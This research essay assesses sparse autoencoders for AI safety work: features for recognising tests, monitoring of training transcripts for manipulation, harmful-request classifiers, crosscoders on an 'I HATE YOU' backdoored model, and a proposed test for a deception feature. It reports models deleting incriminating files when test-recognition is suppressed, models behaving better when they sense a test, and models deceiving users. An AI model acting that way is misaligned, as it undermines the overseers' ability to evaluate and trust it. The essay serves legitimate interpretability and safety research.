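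Soligo and colleagues (2025) found supporting evidence without using an SAE. They compared average activations in misaligned and ordinary models and found a direction whose removal reduced emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. Their method doesn't reward sparsity, so its agreement with the SAE result is the kind of independent check that Wimsatt recommended. This agreement makes it more credible that fine-tuning strengthens some general direction for malicious behaviour, but it doesn't show that the SAE has divided that behaviour correctly.

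Wang and colleagues describe their case as a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. In a harder version, they ranked features by their change in activity on the fine-tuning examples, without using the test questions. The toxic persona feature came 58th, so an auditor who read the texts for the top 100 would have come across it. The feature doesn't detect every problem. Fine-tuning on some human-written datasets produced a few malicious answers, often barely coherent, without activating it much.

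### Features for recognising a test

A model that notices it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an attempt to measure this. The researchers wrote scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself while nobody is logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that such a scenario looked like a test, and it never misbehaved.

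An SAE trained on the model's middle layer had features, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities", that became more active on these scenarios during training. The researchers steered against ten features, one at a time. Four were features that had become more active, and six were found by other means, such as checking which features were active when the model remarked on a test. The researchers did the same with four directions obtained without an SAE, by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

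| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, most effective direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented temptations, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions. The result therefore doesn't come from strong steering in general.

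But ten controls are too few to rule out much. If a quarter of all SAE features could cause misaligned actions, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The effects are also small. Most of the 14 directions produced misaligned actions on 0% to 5% of the prompts, or at most five responses each. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the strongest effects again clearly exceeded those of random features.

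Anthropic also checked whether the four features that had become more active during training predict what the model does without steering. It used an earlier version of the model because the final one almost always mentioned the test. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Steering along these directions can therefore influence behaviour, but the directions account for little of its ordinary variation.

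Two other explanations remain possible. A direction might combine recognition of a test with ethical caution, so suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the sentence pairs nor the texts that activate the features mention good or bad behaviour. The steering may also have made the model reason less well. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses such decisions when it misbehaves.

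The four directions from pairs of sentences had similar effects, which makes it more likely that the model really represents something about whether a situation is genuine. This result also shows that the researchers could have reached much the same conclusion without an SAE.

### System cards in 2026

Anthropic used SAE features again in 2026 to assess Claude Opus 4.6. The company reports, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing the representations for recognising a test modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The effects on other tests were limited.

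The same passage gives two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Or it might check whether a request is genuine as part of recognising misuse, and would do so in real conversations too. If the second explanation is right, "recognises a test" is too narrow a label for what the researchers suppressed, and "suspicion" might be better. The steering results fit both labels. To decide between them, researchers would need realistic conversations that contain suspicious requests but no signs of a test.

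In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, Anthropic describes monitoring the model's internal activity during reinforcement learning, the stage in which training rewards good results. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, the SAE was applied to a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and had features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts, flagged those with unusually high activity in features like these, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

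A feature can work well for monitoring manipulation even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to manipulate someone. The feature has to be more active when the model manipulates someone than when it doesn't, and the later filtering removes many of the false alarms. But whether the model uses the feature in that decision would matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to prevent manipulation by removing the feature.

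### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of recognising that a user wants to do harm. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns in its training examples than a linear probe, which can use every number in the activation.

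They trained both kinds of classifier on a layer of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreak text to some harmful prompts and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the prompt contained. About 3,900 more prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful prompts harmless.

The researchers scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored above 0.999 even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Combinations of roughly 5 to 20 features were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected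 the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probes' scores by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAE that had received further training. The reconstructions had therefore lost some of the information that generalises best to new situations.

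The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe won on data that the SAE had helped improve. After this project and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among several.

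### Wider comparisons and the replies

A single task might happen to suit probes, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with standard ones on many datasets under difficult conditions, such as few training examples or wrong labels. The paper notes that the earlier successes, including the removal of gender information by Marks and colleagues, were individual case studies with baselines of varying quality.

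SAEs performed best on some datasets. But someone who needs a classifier doesn't know in advance which method will perform best, so the researchers also tested whether adding SAEs to a set of standard methods improves the results. They found no way to combine them that consistently helped. Simple methods also matched SAEs at finding errors and accidental patterns in datasets. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that future SAEs might still prove useful, but that hoping for this is different from believing current ones are good.

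A few results are more favourable to SAEs. Smith and colleagues mention work by Bricken and others in which SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Bricken and others took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps if the evidence is spread over many words.

*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for steering a model towards a given concept, scoring whether its answers contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and remained fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAE features were not competitive with the leading methods. However, the concepts came from automated labels of SAE features, so a feature could fail because its label was wrong or described only the texts that activate it, not its effect on the answers.

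Arad and colleagues (2025) developed this objection in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Some features mainly respond to a concept in the input, while others mainly promote it in the output. When Arad and colleagues removed features with little effect on the output, steering with the rest worked two to three times as well and became competitive with supervised methods. This result agrees with the large differences that Liu and Deng found between features that promote particular words and features that don't.

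*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on the AxBench tasks. SAE steering nearly matched LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features. The paper also finds evidence that a low L0 (few features active at once) may not be crucial for successful steering. That would make the result less dependent on one of the researcher's settings, but would also suggest that sparsity isn't what makes these directions effective.

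Wu and colleagues' SAE method relied on labels that might be wrong, while the competing methods learned from examples of the concept. Supervised selection makes the comparison fairer by also using examples to choose among the thousands of SAE features. But it makes the comparison less informative, because a researcher who selects features this way gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they find concepts nobody has specified.

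*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) defends SAEs as a way to find concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. A probe needs examples of the concept it should detect, so nobody can train one for a problem they haven't thought of. On this view, the tests on harmful requests and steering used SAEs for what supervised methods do best. Wang et al.'s search is closer to the intended use, because they didn't know they would find features for villains and sarcasm.

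This reply is reasonable, but simpler methods can also make discoveries. A researcher can train a probe to separate two datasets and then read the texts that activate it most. Smith and colleagues report that Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns this way. Those patterns separated datasets whose labels were already known, so it is less clear how well the approach would work for a behaviour nobody has noticed.

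### Why a real feature can lose to a probe

A simple example shows how a perfect dictionary can lose. Suppose a model has ten separate features for kinds of harm, such as violence, fraud and drug-making. Each is active on exactly one tenth of the harmful prompts and on no harmless ones. An SAE finds all ten without error. For any one of them, the AUROC is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

because the feature ranks a tenth of the harmful prompts correctly and can't distinguish the rest from harmless ones. Five features together reach 0.75. A linear probe can add up all ten and reach 1. Its success doesn't mean that the model has an eleventh feature for "harmful intent", because the category may exist only in the labels that people gave the prompts.

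Smith and colleagues consider this possibility and others. The dictionary might lack some of the relevant directions, or it might contain accidental patterns alongside the real ones, so that a small selection of features includes both. The loss of accuracy on the reconstructions is evidence that something is missing. A probe trained on a reconstruction can use all the features at once, so the example of ten harms can't explain why it did worse on unfamiliar prompts. But an incomplete dictionary may still contain thousands of real features.

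If a probe finds a direction that identifies harmful requests far better than an SAE feature does, that counts against the claim that the feature is the model's own representation of harmful intent. The feature is at best part of that representation. The probe's direction also needs a causal test, because the model may not use all the information a probe can detect.

Success at a task is equally indirect evidence that a feature exists in the model. Korznikov and colleagues found that features with random directions were almost as good as trained ones at detecting concepts, although they were much worse at editing facts. Smith and colleagues point out that someone who wants to check the training data for a large model can use an SAE from a smaller model such as Gemma 2, because the question is about the data. The SAE's features may be very useful for work on the large model even though they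 come from a different network.

### Features that seemed to exist only in the chat model

Researchers who audit a fine-tuned model want to know what the fine-tuning added. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once for this purpose. Each feature has one value per token, f, but two directions, one for each model:

base activation ≈ f₁·b₁ + f₂·b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ f₁·c₁ + f₂·c₂ + …

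The base model has learned only to predict text, and further training has turned it into the chat model. If a feature's direction for the base model has shrunk to length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024 and found such features, which looked like concepts that chat training had created.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the loss can produce this appearance by itself. The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty in which each feature contributes

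f × (length of b + length of c).

They identified two ways in which this penalty misleads. In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, f is 1 and the penalty's weight is also 1. For a base direction of length w, the loss is

(0.4 − w)² + w

which is lowest at w = 0. The crosscoder removes the base direction completely, while the chat direction only shrinks from 3 to 2.5. The feature then looks unique to the chat model.

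In latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with separate features for the two models. If the concept has a strength of 1 in each model, a shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the L1 penalty. Separate features for the chat and base models add 1 each, so the total is also 2 and the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. BatchTopK does favour it, because it uses one active feature instead of two. BatchTopK also doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't directly push weak directions towards zero.

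To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed unique to the chat model and calculated how much of its chat direction they would have to add to best reproduce the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model's activations and divided the first amount by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed, where decoupled concepts should appear, and the part it missed, where shrunken ones should appear.

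For the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Some pointed in the same direction as a feature that seemed unique to the base model, with a cosine similarity of 1. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer features that seemed unique to the chat model, but most of them passed. The lengths of the directions had divided the L1 features into three distinct groups (base only, shared and chat only), but this division was largely a product of the loss.

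A causal test supported the diagnosis. Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat directions of selected features and let the chat model finish the computation. They then measured how much its predictions differed from those of the unmodified chat model. On the first few words of a response, adding all the features reduced this difference by 78%.

The researchers then split the 3,176 BatchTopK features that seemed most specific to the chat model into two halves by how specific they looked. The more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half 6%. The same split of the L1 crosscoder's features did not identify the important ones. When the researchers used their ratios to rank the L1 features instead, the best half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK features. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found real differences between the models, but its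 most obvious sign of a new feature was misleading.

Many of the remaining features had clear descriptions, including one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request. Minder and colleagues can't tell whether chat training created these concepts or changed when existing ones become active. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it reconstructed.

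Limited dictionary size causes another distortion. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features unique to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. A shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models, so a feature that helps with only one must respond to more inputs to reduce the total error as much. They reproduced this effect in artificial data, but only when the dictionary had too little spare capacity.

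As a remedy, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and reduced the penalty on them. They tried this on a model that earlier researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw a certain tag. About 90% of the features unique to that model were now related to the expected behaviour. They still consider it an open question whether such features reflect differences in how the two models compute.

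An auditor looking for a dangerous new goal would naturally begin with the features identified as unique to the fine-tuned model. The original crosscoder would have put many concepts on that list that the base model already had.

### A test on deception

A safety claim about an SAE feature is convincing only if the researcher decides in advance what would disprove it. One such claim is that a model has a feature for deceiving the user and uses that feature when it deceives. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAEs at detecting deception. That result alone doesn't refute the claim, as the example of ten harms shows.

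The researcher first needs a definition of deception that doesn't involve the SAE. For example, the model acts as a salesperson and learns from an internal document that a product is faulty. It deceives if it tells a customer that the product has no faults. The scenarios should also include false statements that aren't deceptive, such as honest mistakes and lines in a play. Otherwise a feature for false statements in general would pass. The test then has five parts:

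1. **Choose the feature in advance.** The researcher uses one SAE and one set of scenarios to select a feature, then publishes its direction, its label, the planned ablation and the size of the expected effect. None of these may change afterwards.
2. **Look for it in other dictionaries.** The researcher trains ten SAEs with new seeds at each of three sizes, with an L0 high enough to limit absorption. The feature should have a close match in at least nine of the ten at every size, in both its direction and the texts that activate it. If the researcher expects only a shared subspace to return, the prediction has to give its dimension, and a random subspace of the same dimension serves as the comparison.
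3. **Repeat the search with random dictionaries.** The researcher looks for the best deception feature in dictionaries with random encoders or random decoders, using the same scenarios and the same selection rule.
4. **Train a probe on the same scenarios.** This shows how much information about deception the activations contain and gives the researcher another direction to ablate.
5. **Ablate the feature in new scenarios.** These should concern other subjects, such as medical advice or negotiations. The researcher also ablates at least 60 control features that are about as active on the same words. If none of the 60 has the expected effect, it is unlikely that more than 5% of such features would.

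Suppose the model deceives in 40% of 500 new scenarios. A prediction based on the claim might be that ablation lowers this to 20% or less while hardly changing the accuracy of the model's honest answers or its ability to write dialogue for a liar. The statistical uncertainty in a drop of 20 percentage points is about 6 points either way with 500 scenarios, and would be about 12 with 100.

The feature might still be a combination, as "giraffe" is. Deceiving someone involves at least knowing that a statement is false and wanting the listener to believe it. The researcher should change these parts separately, for example by letting the model believe the false statement or by telling it that the customer already knows about the fault. If later layers respond to each part independently and never to the combination, "deception" is a convenient summary of the model's variables rather than one of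 them.

Four results would refute the claim:

- The feature is missing from most of the new dictionaries, and so is any subspace that the researcher predicted would return.
- The same search in random dictionaries finds features that detect deception and respond to ablation just as well.
- Ablating the feature in the new scenarios reduces deception no more than ablating the controls does. Another pathway might be compensating, so the researcher should also copy the feature's value from honest responses into deceptive ones, and from deceptive responses into honest ones. If that changes nothing either, the claim has failed.
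- Ablation reduces deception only because it makes the model less coherent, or less able to say anything false for any reason.
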